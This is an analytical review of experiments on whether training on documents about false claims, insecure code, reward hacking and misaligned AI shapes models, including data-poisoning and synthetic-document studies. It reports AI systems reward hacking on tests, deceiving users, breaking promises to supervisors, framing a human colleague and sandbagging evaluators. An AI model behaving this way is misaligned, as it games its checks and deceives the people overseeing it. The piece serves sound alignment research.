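Other clues were just as ineffective. Before using the technique on a model, the researchers trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the technique, but this didn't reduce the model's belief in the claims. Telling a trained model at test time that it had just learned something false, and should answer from common sense, lowered its belief only slightly. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made no difference. Berglund and colleagues had found that models can learn to favor the more reliable of two sources, but their training data let the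 model work out which source that was, whereas here every document supported the same claim.

### Why the labels worked only on egregious claims

A disclaimer could make each document much less persuasive without changing these results, because the researchers used far more documents than a plausible claim needs. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the standard training set had 40,000. If a disclaimer made each document count for a quarter as much, for example, 40,000 labeled documents would have the same effect as 10,000 unlabeled ones. That is enough to produce strong belief in subtle claims and pre-cutoff news, at least on direct questions. Egregious claims benefit from more documents, so disclaimers would mainly reduce belief in those.

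This can't easily explain everything, because scores kept rising past 10,000 documents on a harder test, in which the model reads full true and false accounts and decides which is likelier. A large loss of persuasiveness would probably have been visible there. Repeating the disclaimer experiment with 2,000 or 5,000 documents would help settle the matter. It would also be closer to ordinary pretraining, where a claim that people mention only to reject may not reach tens of thousands of documents.

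Another possible explanation is that a label helps when the model has already learned the correct alternative. Llama's earlier training data covered the inverse square law of gravity many times, so the model could fall back on the correct law. The data probably contained much less about how Roman concrete repairs itself. More generally, the probability a model gave a false claim before training accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in how much it believed the claim afterward (r² near 0.6 on most measures). The longer disclaimer identified the false parts of the story, but Slocum and colleagues don't describe it as giving the truth instead. The experiment therefore didn't test a replacement fact, the kind of correction that worked best on people.

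Each document was about 500 tokens long and, after a short disclaimer, was written as if the false claim were true. Most of the training signal therefore came from predicting confident statements of that claim. A real article debunking a myth would usually spend more of its length explaining why the myth is wrong, so these experiments are better evidence about the effects of labeling bad text than about the effects of refuting it.

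### Pretending that a claim is true

Instructing the model to pretend the claims were true did prevent it from learning them. The researchers wrote synthetic chats that began with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the user's first message. In the prompt, they described the story as "a FALSE set of facts" and told the model that it "must pretend as if these facts are true." After training on these chats, they tested the model without the system prompt, and it did not treat any of the four classes of claim as true.

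Slocum and colleagues think that the training changed a part of the model that handles role-play but did not change its ordinary truthful character. The toy model of insecure code in the first section suggests a related explanation, that training changes little when a model already expects its training text. Llama readily pretends that something is true when prompted to, so it could predict the false replies fairly well without changing what it believed.

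Predictability can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer summarized the false story, which should also have made the rest of the document easier to predict, yet it gave no such protection. The format also mattered. When the researchers put the instruction to pretend at the top of documents instead of chats, it fully prevented belief only in egregious claims, though it substantially lowered scores on the comparison of true and false accounts. The assistant has learned to follow system prompts in chats, not instructions that appear as ordinary text at the top of a document.

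This result has limited relevance to articles about misbehaving AI, because an article that condemns cheating doesn't contain a request to pretend to cheat. It is more relevant to the tags and permissions that developers attach to examples of bad behavior during training, which a later section covers.

### From stated belief to decisions

Evidence varies on how much a false belief affects what a model does. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on unlabeled documents used the implanted claims in practical tasks, except for the egregious ones. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, report a much weaker connection between belief and behavior. They trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matched truthful ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In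 a game called Guess the Capital, where a fixed procedure turned the models' factual answers into a choice of card, the false documents raised the rate of false choices by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

Variety in the training text is one possible reason for the difference. When Slocum and colleagues used the same number of documents but made them less varied, models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, though the models became much less likely to use the claim in other contexts. Whatever the reason, a warning could affect a model's decisions without changing its stated beliefs, or the reverse, and the disclaimer experiments focused on belief.

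### Insecure code with and without warnings

Enkhbayar tested how warnings affect a model's behavior. He finetuned Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about three billion weights, on text about insecure code and then asked it to write programs that could easily contain a vulnerability, such as database queries and login systems. In one condition, the training text presented insecure code as correct. In another, the same kind of code was labeled with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" and "INSECURE." Other conditions described vulnerabilities in prose without any code, or mentioned them in passing in fiction and news stories. Enkhbayar mixed clean code into the training text in every condition.

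| Training text | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with a copied warning | Insecure outputs, if there were 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% | 5 |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% | 25 |
| Insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% | 23 |
| Prose descriptions of vulnerabilities | 33.3% | 12% | 10 |
| Passing mentions | 23.3% | 0% | 7 |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% | 3 |

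Enkhbayar concludes that training on code with warnings teaches insecure coding as effectively as training on the code alone, because the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% isn't statistically significant. But the difference could still be real, and how well the result supports his conclusion depends on how many outputs he tested.

The paper doesn't give the number of outputs per condition. The smallest number that fits all six rates of insecure code is 30, as in the last column. With 30 outputs per condition, the 6.7-point gap is a difference of two outputs, with a 95% margin of error of about 20 points either way. The warnings could have made the model anywhere from 27 points less likely to 13 points more likely to write insecure code. If the number was 60, which also fits the 12% in the table while 30 does not, the margin is about 14 points.

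Suppose the warnings had reduced insecure outputs from 25 of 30 (83%) to 18 of 30 (60%). Most developers would consider that a useful improvement, but Fisher's exact test, which Enkhbayar used, would still have found no significant difference (p = 0.08). So the experiment can rule out that the warnings work almost perfectly, but not that they help a fair amount.

The comparison with the untrained model is much more convincing. Training on warned code raised the rate of insecure code by 60 percentage points. With only 30 outputs the margin of error is wide, but the rise is still at least 40 points, so the warnings didn't make the code harmless as training data.

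Removing the code seems to have helped more than labeling it. The prose descriptions led to 43 percentage points less insecure code than the warned examples did, a gap too large to be explained by chance in sampling the outputs. Enkhbayar notes that the descriptions still doubled the rate compared with no training, but that is a difference between ten and five insecure outputs out of 30, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). These calculations also assume that a second training run would give a similar model. The paper reports one rate per condition and doesn't mention repeating the training.

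### A warning in every output

The 100% in the table matters as much as the 76.7%. Every output of the warning-trained model included a warning like those in its training data, so the experiment did not measure how often the model writes insecure code without one. The two imaginary models in the first section, one that kept the cases apart and one that did not, would have looked much the same in a test where every answer began with a warning. The disclaimer experiments are more informative here because they tested belief by asking ordinary questions.

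The copied warnings may mean, as Enkhbayar suggests, that the model was completing a rigid pattern without understanding the words. But a model that understood the warning perfectly would also follow it with insecure code, because that is what comes next in such documents. The model's first error was to answer a request for working code with an example of what not to write.

It is a little surprising that it did so every time. Enkhbayar says he mixed in clean code so that the insecure examples would be a small fraction of the data. A model that had learned those proportions would usually answer without a warning. Perhaps the clean code covered other tasks, so nearly every database query in the training data came with a warning. The model would then have learned to answer requests for queries with labeled bad examples. If so, adding secure, unlabeled answers to the same kinds of request could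 have made a large difference. The paper doesn't give the size or composition of the training sets, so this is a guess.

To find out what the model does without a warning, a researcher could start its answer with an ordinary first line of code, or block it from writing "DO NOT USE," and then count the insecure programs. A rate near the original 17% would mean that the model had learned to write insecure code only under a warning, while a rate near 77% would mean that the warning had almost no effect.

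The harm that the labeled outputs could do depends on who receives them. A programmer who sees "DO NOT USE" above a query will probably ask for another one. But a warning comment gives no protection when an AI agent writes a program and runs it immediately, because comments don't affect how a program runs.

### Do warned and unwarned code share a feature?

To explain why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that breaks the activity into thousands of components called features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a programming language or a tone of voice.

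Enkhbayar compared a model writing insecure code without a warning, insecure code with a warning, and secure code. Feature 8684, which a public database associates with code execution, had a strength of 150 to 180 in both insecure cases and less than 20 in the secure one. He also trained a linear probe to detect the unwarned insecure code, and it detected the warned insecure code with 100% confidence. He concludes that the model doesn't distinguish describing a vulnerability from creating one, and therefore learns the same thing from both.

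The trouble with this argument is that the model was writing insecure code in both cases. We would expect a feature that detects insecure code to be active with or without a warning, since it would be a worse detector if a label turned it off. If the warning does affect the model, the effect should appear in features that differ between warned and unwarned code, but Enkhbayar reports only what the two have in common. Comparing code with prose that describes the same vulnerability would be a better test of his idea.

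There is independent evidence that models represent insecure code in this way without any training on warnings. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) found that code-writing models have internal representations that distinguish secure from vulnerable code far better than the models do when prompted to. The researchers could use these representations to steer a model toward either kind of code. Feature 8684 may belong to such a representation, but its label refers to code execution in general, and it is odd that a general code-execution feature would barely activate when the model writes secure code.

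Enkhbayar measured insecure outputs in Llama-3.2-3B but, to explain them, examined features in Google's Gemma-2-2B, because ready-made autoencoders existed for it. The two models could well work alike, but a feature in one can't directly account for the behavior of the other.

### Interventions that don't match the main results

Enkhbayar then tested 15 system prompts to try to undo what the model had learned, but his results are hard to reconcile with the table. He reports that asking for secure code had no effect and that saying security didn't matter raised insecure outputs from 7% to 20%. Yet he had reported that the warning-trained model wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time, and no condition in the table has a rate of 7%. If the starting rate was 7%, asking for secure code could have lowered it only slightly.

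Telling the model in another prompt that its training might be compromised brought the rate down to 0%. The starting rate was 7% of 30 outputs, not 76.7%, so the drop was only from two insecure programs to none. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that prompting doesn't fix the problem.

Setting four selected features to zero while the model was writing also failed, leaving the rate of insecure code at 88%. This rate differs from both the 76.7% for warned code and the 83.3% for unwarned code. The 88% may come from Gemma, since the features do, but the paper gives no other results for insecure code from that model. According to the relevant figure's caption, the intervention was on feature 8684, which isn't one of the four.

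The only lasting remedy in the paper was to finetune the model again with the features held at zero, after which it wrote no insecure code. Enkhbayar infers that the habit lies deep in the weights and that only further training can remove it. But the second round of training might have worked without changing the features. He does not report repeating it with the features left alone, or with randomly chosen features set to zero, which would have tested this. Steering also succeeded in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections*, which suggests that changes made while a model is writing can sometimes reduce insecure code, although those models had not been trained on warned code.

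None of this affects the finding that the warning-trained model wrote a lot of insecure code, but it does mean that the paper's explanation and proposed fix have little support so far. Enkhbayar submitted the work, a small project, to a research mentoring program. A larger replication that published its training data and number of outputs would be more useful than further analysis of these figures.

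### Warned documents about reward hacking

Safety writing is more often about AI systems that cheat than about database queries. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described, without warnings, three ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program before the tests can run. Afterward, the models mentioned the specific cheats in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% before. But they almost never used the cheats unless a prompt encouraged it.

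An informal experiment posted online in June 2026 added warnings to documents of this kind. A language model wrote a warning for the start and end of each document, and the experimenter trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on the documents either with or without these warnings. The Qwen model learned about the cheats from both versions, judging by how often it later mentioned them.

The models were then trained with reinforcement learning on 93 programming problems with faulty tests, with two runs for each version of the documents and two for a model trained on neither. Only the models trained on the documents began to cheat. Their rates varied from run to run but were broadly similar for the two versions. But most of the cheating consisted of writing the expected answers into the program, a method the documents did not describe. The runs without documents also spent much of their time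 learning to keep their reasoning short, so they had less opportunity to discover any cheat. No group was trained on unrelated documents first, so it is hard to tell how much the descriptions of cheating contributed.

The experimenter also measured misalignment before the reinforcement learning, by averaging scores on six tests. In one, an AI trading assistant can invent a violation by a human colleague to expand its own role. The original model scored 0.023, where higher means more misaligned. The table shows the scores after training on the documents with two random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

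| | First seed | Second seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without warnings | 0.062 | 0.142 | 0.102 |
| Documents with warnings | 0.147 | 0.073 | 0.110 |

The first seed alone would suggest that warnings more than doubled misalignment, and the second alone that they halved it. The averages differ by 0.008, while changing the seed moved the score by 0.07 to 0.08 within each group. A standard calculation from these four numbers puts the true difference between about −0.23 and +0.24, a range wider than any score in the table. The results are therefore compatible with warnings greatly increasing misalignment, eliminating it, or having no effect.

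The experiment provides somewhat better evidence about the documents themselves, since all four scores are well above the original model's. Warnings alone don't seem to explain the higher scores. When the experimenter trained the model on documents that carried warnings but covered two unrelated subjects, it scored 0.043 and 0.032, though each score comes from a single run.

The scores may also be inaccurate. Golechha and colleagues had dropped two of the six tests from their own average. One asks about the model's goals, and the original grader had counted empty or evasive answers as misaligned. The other contains an offer to help the model escape, written in a simple code that most open models couldn't decipher, so they scored zero regardless of their inclinations.

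Their results also suggest that a finding from one seed or model may not hold for another. After training on unwarned documents, misalignment rose significantly in only two of their four models. They also put the smallest model through the whole process, including reinforcement learning, with two seeds, and it framed the colleague in 65% of cases with one and 39% with the other. If scores in the warned-document experiment vary as much as its four runs suggest, it would take about 20 runs per group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

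## Documents that say an AI does or does not cheat

Hu and colleagues trained Anthropic models on one of two sets of synthetic documents, one describing Claude as an AI that cheats whenever it can and the other as an AI that never cheats. The sets differed in how they described AI behavior, whereas adding a warning to a document about reward hacking leaves that description unchanged.

### Opposite claims in similar words

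Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote both sets from short lists of facts, which included four pairs of opposites.

| Subject | "Always cheats" documents | "Never cheats" documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's main aim | Maximizing its reward | Fulfilling the user's intent |
| Claude's conduct | Reward hacks at every chance | Never reward hacks |
| Anthropic's training environments | Vulnerable to reward hacking | Completely secure against it |
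| Most efficient way to maximize reward | Reward hacking | Following the user's intent |

The "always cheats" list had three more facts, including that a language model focused on maximizing reward will naturally end up reward hacking. Both sets of documents discussed reward hacking without showing a model doing it, so the trained models had no examples to copy.

Both sets also used terms related to AI and reward hacking at similar rates, and far more often than Wikipedia does. Training on frequent mentions of reward hacking could change a model's behavior simply by making the subject more salient. If that were the only effect, both sets would shift the rate of cheating in the same direction. If one set raises cheating and the other lowers it, the difference must come from what the documents claim.

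Hu and colleagues noticed that the extra training made models less capable, for example at writing correct Python programs. This loss of ability could change how often a model cheats, but it should affect both groups of models in much the same way. Comparing the two groups with each other is therefore more informative than comparing either with the original model, which had no extra training.

The design can't show which claims mattered. A model might cheat more because it has learned that Claude cheats, that Claude cares about reward, or that cheating is worthwhile. The "never cheats" documents also combined a denial with a positive description of what Claude does instead. In the experiments on negated descriptions, people often forgot the "not" when they had no opposite to remember, and these documents provided an opposite.

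The experiment also does not isolate the effect of condemnation. Like the park signs about past visitors, the two sets of documents differ in what they present as normal, whereas safety writing usually describes cheating as both common and wrong. *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post from early 2025, asked whether the "never cheats" documents also said that Claude should not cheat. The post could not answer this because the folder of documents was not public, but Hu later posted a working link.

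### How often the models cheated

The main test used requests that involved several files and made cheating tempting, mostly in ways closer to overselling than to sabotage. One request was for a persuasive phone review emphasizing the phone's strengths, and a model counted as reward hacking if it exaggerated the features or played down reported problems. Another was for a list of likely political donors, to be judged only on the number of names and their wealth.

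The models had not been through post-training, so each prompt included example answers to show them what to do. None of the examples involved cheating. The models reasoned in a scratchpad that the prompt described as hidden from oversight. Other language models judged the answers and looked for reasoning about maximizing reward. The table gives the results for XL, the largest model in an internal series, and for a separate base version of Claude Haiku.

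| | Original model | After "always cheats" | After "never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, XL | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Reward hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning about reward, XL | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Reasoning about reward, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Reward hacking in the XL model rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the "always cheats" documents and fell to 3.5% after the "never cheats" documents. Haiku's rate changed in the same directions. Merely mentioning reward hacking can't explain these opposite changes, but it may have raised both results by about 1.6 points, because their midpoint of 6.3% is that far above the original rate. However, the rise may also have been larger than the fall because the "always cheats" documents made a stronger case, with seven facts against four, and because a rate of 4.7% has little room to fall.

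Two models in the series did not follow the pattern. The "always cheats" documents did not increase reward hacking in the L model, and Hu and colleagues don't know why. This result could be due to chance, since results can vary widely between training runs, as they did for Golechha and colleagues.

The other exception was the S model, which didn't cheat less after training on the "never cheats" documents. It struggled with the task, and about 10% to 15% of its answers were off topic both before and after training. Hu and colleagues think this hid any improvement. That is plausible, because XL and Haiku each improved by only 1.2 points.

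Haiku then received a small amount of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers, which let the researchers test it on other tasks. After the "always cheats" documents, it was more deceptive in the file tasks and more likely to give political answers that matched the user's stated views. The "never cheats" documents made it less likely to match users' views but had no effect on deception.

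Cheating on programming tests was much rarer. The "always cheats" version tried to replace the test in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the version trained on neither set and 0.01% for the "never cheats" version. Only the "always cheats" version ever succeeded, in 0.03% of cases. These differences match the other results, but behavior this rare is weak evidence on its own.

### Why denying the cheating increased talk of reward

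The "never cheats" documents made the XL model cheat less, but it reasoned about reward more than four times as often as before. A developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the documents worked, depending on whether they looked only at the model's answers or only at its reasoning.

Hu and colleagues attribute the increase in reasoning about reward to the claim that following the user's intent is the best way to maximize reward. Some of the documents discussed maximizing reward to support that claim. A model that learned this claim could think about reward and then do what the user wanted, which would explain why the reasoning increased while the cheating decreased.

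The sheer amount of text about reward is another possible cause. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models trained on narrow sets of data, including synthetic documents. When these models read unrelated web text, their internal activity still showed the subject of their training. The researchers suspect that keeping this subject active at all times helps a model predict the training documents, which all share it. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces.

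Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, left ordinary web text out of some of their training to make models more likely to bring up the new information during tests. Hu and colleagues also describe training on synthetic documents without mixing in other text, which may be why their models brought up reward.

The judge often flagged the S model's reasoning after the "never cheats" training, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the model was reciting facts from the documents, not thinking about the request. They also checked the XL model and concluded that its increase was genuine.

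Both explanations are probably partly right. Removing the claim about the best way to maximize reward, while still mentioning reward just as often, would help separate them. Either way, the increase after the "never cheats" documents was small compared with the increase after the "always cheats" documents. If mentioning reward caused all of the smaller increase, it would also account for a quarter of the larger one in XL (1.7 of 6.8 points) and about a twentieth in Haiku.

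The increase could still matter if it changes why a model behaves well. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, taken from different points in its reinforcement learning. They finetuned one copy on documents stating that the grader, the program that scores a model's answers in training, rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. They finetuned a second copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

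A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The documents described what the grader rewards and what the leaders want but never how models behave, so the models could not simply have been imitating an AI they had read about.

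This suggests that a model told that honest work is the best way to earn reward may work honestly only while it believes that. This risk was much larger for the version with more reinforcement learning, whereas the models in the main test by Hu and colleagues had received no reinforcement learning.

The o3 experiment also shows that mentioning a good behavior can help. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before the finetuning. Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both sets drew attention to honesty and keeping promises. Without the opposite set for comparison, readers could easily have credited the improvement to the claim about what the grader rewards.

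### Which effects survived post-training

Hu and colleagues next gave the Haiku models more realistic post-training. Some versions learned from example conversations, while others went through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers.

| | After example conversations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | No increase | No increase, except from 0.1% to 1.5% in one variant |
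| Replacing programming tests | About zero | About zero |
| Reward hacking in the file tasks | Slightly higher after "always cheats", no change after "never cheats" | Slightly higher after "always cheats", lower after "never cheats" |
| Reasoning about reward | Higher after both sets, by under 1 point | Higher after both sets, by under 1 point when the scratchpad was hidden |
| Political flattery | No significant change with Anthropic's usual data mix | Higher after "always cheats" or lower after "never cheats" |

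Post-training therefore removed nearly all of the most harmful effects and weakened the rest. The remaining increases in reward hacking were small, and some may not be statistically significant. The researchers tested each kind of post-training separately, but a developer would normally use both, which would probably remove more of the effects.

Some of the remaining influence did not depend on written reasoning. When models had to answer political questions without a scratchpad, the "always cheats" documents still increased flattery after the standard reinforcement learning, and the "never cheats" documents reduced it after every variant. A developer who monitored only the models' reasoning would have missed these effects.

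Reinforcement learning left more of the effects in place than training on conversations did. Hu and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning works with the model's own answers, while conversations show it someone else's. If a model rarely deceives anyone, reinforcement learning has few deceptive answers to penalize.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the opposite order in a different setting. They trained models on documents that described choosing ships for trade either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They then trained the models on choices where both motives gave the same answer, using either example answers or reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In later tests where the motives conflicted, the charter documents raised rule-following over a control model by 34 points with example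 answers, but by only 8 points with reinforcement learning.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Baines and colleagues used example answers from the same ship-choosing task, all compatible with the charter, while the conversations in the Haiku experiment covered an assistant's general conduct. The behavior that later training rewards or demonstrates probably matters more than the training method. Another model trained on the charter documents followed the rules in 90% of conflicts, but in only 13% when the researchers changed 2% of the later examples to favor profit. A few examples of successful cheating might likewise erase the benefit of "never cheats" documents.

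When the models trained with reinforcement learning were allowed to reason in writing, the one trained on the charter documents sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway. As with the XL model's thoughts about reward, text from the documents can appear in a model's reasoning without determining its actions.

Post-training can also hide an effect that returns later. Hu and colleagues took models that rarely reasoned about reward after being trained to be helpful, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded both honest and cheating solutions. All the models began to cheat more, including those that had not been trained on the documents. But the models trained on the "always cheats" documents reasoned about reward substantially more often than the others. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) ran a related test with documents that called reward hacking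 acceptable.

### The size of the dose

The "always cheats" set was about 60% larger than the "never cheats" set because the researchers had added the extra facts to it. Most of the change in reward hacking appeared within about 59 million tokens, so the difference in size probably had little effect. But the extra facts linked a focus on reward with cheating, so their content may have increased both the reasoning and the cheating after training on the "always cheats" documents.

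Even 59 million tokens is roughly 44 million words, or about 440 books of 100,000 words each. *Consider keeping your threat models private* points out that a small group of people could not publish that much about a single risk. It recommends private discussion only for risks that are new and hard to think of, or especially terrible. But 59 million tokens would be only a hundred-thousandth of the text used to pretrain the largest Olmo 3 model. Grouping the documents at the end of pretraining was at least as unrealistic as using so many. Tice and colleagues have since run larger tests with discussion of AI in the pretraining data.

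Hu and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Their error bars show 68% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. The opposite changes in both XL and Haiku are good evidence that the documents' claims mattered, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

In one respect, the experiment may understate the risk from real safety writing, which often includes transcripts of models cheating. Baines and colleagues found that replacing demonstrations of models following rules with descriptions made documents less effective at teaching those rules. If the same is true of bad behavior, an article that reprints a transcript of a model cheating could influence models more than one that only describes the cheating.

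## Pretraining on discussion of misaligned AI

The web already contains a great deal of writing about misbehaving AI, from novels about murderous computers to technical arguments about how an AI might deceive its developers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that a model could learn to misbehave from such text. TurnTrout (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, set out the idea and called for experiments on it. (TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind.)

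A chatbot's prompt usually tells the model that it is an AI assistant. If most of the model's training text about powerful AI shows AI systems deceiving people and resisting shutdown, the model may predict deception as the likely continuation. Turner's essay raised a separate worry, that safety writing could help a model get around security and monitoring. To do this, the model would only need to know how the monitoring works, regardless of what it had learned about how AIs usually behave.

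The early evidence came from finetuning on large batches of similar documents, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues. It was unclear whether the effect would still occur if the same kind of text were scattered through pretraining. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner says the hypothesis is still "pretty hypothetical."

### Four versions of the pretraining data

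Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled test. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each, all pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained on about 50 billion more. They trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they removed documents that discussed AI and repeated other documents to fill the gap. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems taking a harmful action when facing high-stakes choices, and the other's showed them taking an acceptable one.

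The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the 4,174 test questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions were based on an AI safety textbook and had no matching documents. They test whether the effect generalizes, but only to fairly similar questions, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions in the same two-option format.

The researchers also trained models with the synthetic documents added only late, either during midtraining or during another billion tokens of training afterward. These models were trained on about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, less than a tenth as much as the others. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option when the prompt identified the model as an AI.

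| Training data | Matched questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training | Held-out questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
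| Misalignment documents after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Alignment documents after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 14% | 14% |

A model that guessed would choose the harmful option half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% took the model from slightly better than guessing to about the same as guessing. The rise did not carry over to the held-out questions. The late misalignment documents are better evidence for the hypothesis, because they led models to choose the harmful option well over half the time, even on questions about situations the documents did not cover.

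The alignment documents had a much larger effect than the misalignment documents when both were included throughout pretraining. The alignment documents also helped almost as much on the held-out questions as on the matched ones, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

Some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models could come from the test format. The ordinary model was the most likely to favor an option because of its position, and since the researchers presented the options in both orders, this bias pulls a score toward 50%. But for most prompts, every model chose the first option 40% to 60% of the time. A bias of that size could move a score from 31% to about 35%, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

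### A better model from worse data

After post-training, the model trained on misalignment documents throughout pretraining chose the harmful option less often than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. On the held-out questions, it chose the harmful option 19% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary model. The order was the same under all four system prompts the researchers tried.

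Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to target. A model with a clear internal representation of deception might learn more from an example that discourages deception. This fits the finding that models trained on text filtered to remove toxicity are worse at recognizing it. But the models trained on misalignment documents late had also learned about the behavior, and they were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training. If the explanation is right, the exposure must come early or in large amounts.

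The result could also be a peculiarity of one training run. This model's rate of harmful choices had already fallen sharply in roughly the first 8 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents in its data had not changed. The researchers have no explanation for that drop. They trained one model per condition, at about $35,000 each, and a second run might well give a different result. Their error bars cover different wordings of the questions, not repeated training runs.

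The post-training was also only a weak test of what a developer would do. It used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse responses, but no reinforcement learning. Its safety examples were mostly about users asking for dangerous or toxic material, while the test questions were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. This mismatch may explain why post-training barely improved the ordinary model and made the best models slightly worse.

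### The good documents contained warnings

The alignment documents described good behavior. The researchers also instructed the models that wrote them to explain why the AI acted as it did and "why it would not do the other alternative action." The models could paraphrase the rejected action but not copy its wording from the question.

The published samples follow this instruction. In one, a textbook chapter, an AI finds a security flaw that would let it keep its access after people revoke its permissions. The chapter describes the option of secretly exploiting the flaw, then lists reasons against it in a separate section, such as the risk that someone hostile would use the same back door. In another sample, an AI checks code written by a second AI. The text states that the checker never considered letting a flaw through to gain more autonomy for AI systems, which introduces the idea to deny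 it.

These documents are therefore a form of warning-framed data. The models trained on them behaved much better on the test, even though the documents named the bad option thousands of times.

The alignment documents differ from the warnings that failed in earlier experiments because the bad action never takes place in them. The sqlite3 page prints the insecure code in full, and the disclaimers on false documents were followed by hundreds of words that treated the claim as true. Most of the text in the alignment documents describes what the AI did instead and why, so most of the training signal favors the good action. The documents also present good behavior as normal for AI systems, while the park signs about past thefts didn't present it as normal for visitors.

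It is unknown whether mentioning the bad option helped. Tice and colleagues think it may have, because the filtered model was trained on almost no text about AI systems in high-stakes situations and did worse than models trained on text about such systems resisting temptation. But the filtered model also lacked examples of good behavior, and that alone could explain the difference. A fair test would compare training on the alignment documents with training on versions that describe the same good actions without mentioning the bad option.

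### Stories of misbehavior and text that condemns it

The misalignment documents were also mixed. Some of the fiction is sympathetic to the AI. In one thriller passage, an AI called Nysa hides its abilities from its evaluators so that it can do more good later, and the narrator presents this as patience. But a textbook chapter on this behavior, which is known as sandbagging, has "A Cautionary Case Study" in its title, and says that it does not aim to endorse deception and will discuss safeguards. A mock research paper about an AI that lies about a security flaw also discusses how to prevent such lies.

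All of these documents counted as misalignment documents because the AI in them took the harmful action. Even the cautionary chapter explains at length why deception might seem rational to the AI, and a model could learn from that reasoning regardless of the chapter's stated purpose. The researchers did not measure the effects of the cautionary and sympathetic documents separately, so the rise to 67% and 74% shows that the mixture can do harm, but not how much of that harm came from the cautionary documents.

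The filtering experiment has the same limitation. The filter used word lists to remove any document that contained certain terms, including "HAL 9000," "OpenAI" and "transformer," or that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous." The researchers wanted to catch all 230 sample documents about hostile AI or similar beings, even if that meant losing harmless text, and the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data.

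The removed documents included a news report about a public meeting on military uses of AI, an article advising developers to avoid six types of AI, and a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on professional networking. The fall from 45% to 31% is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI affects how models answer these questions, but it can't show whether fiction, safety research or something else was responsible.

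Separating the effect of depicting misaligned behavior from the effect of condemning it would take two equal sets of documents in which the same AI does the same thing for the same reasons. Only one set would condemn the action. Researchers could then add each set to otherwise identical training data and compare the results.

### OpenAI's test with a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 alignment documents, about 340 million tokens, and another on 230,000 misalignment documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, including with reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so it would not obscure the documents' effect.

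Of the three models, the one trained on alignment documents did best on the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, and the one trained on misalignment documents did worst, as expected. The gaps between the models were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models made far fewer harmful choices than the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

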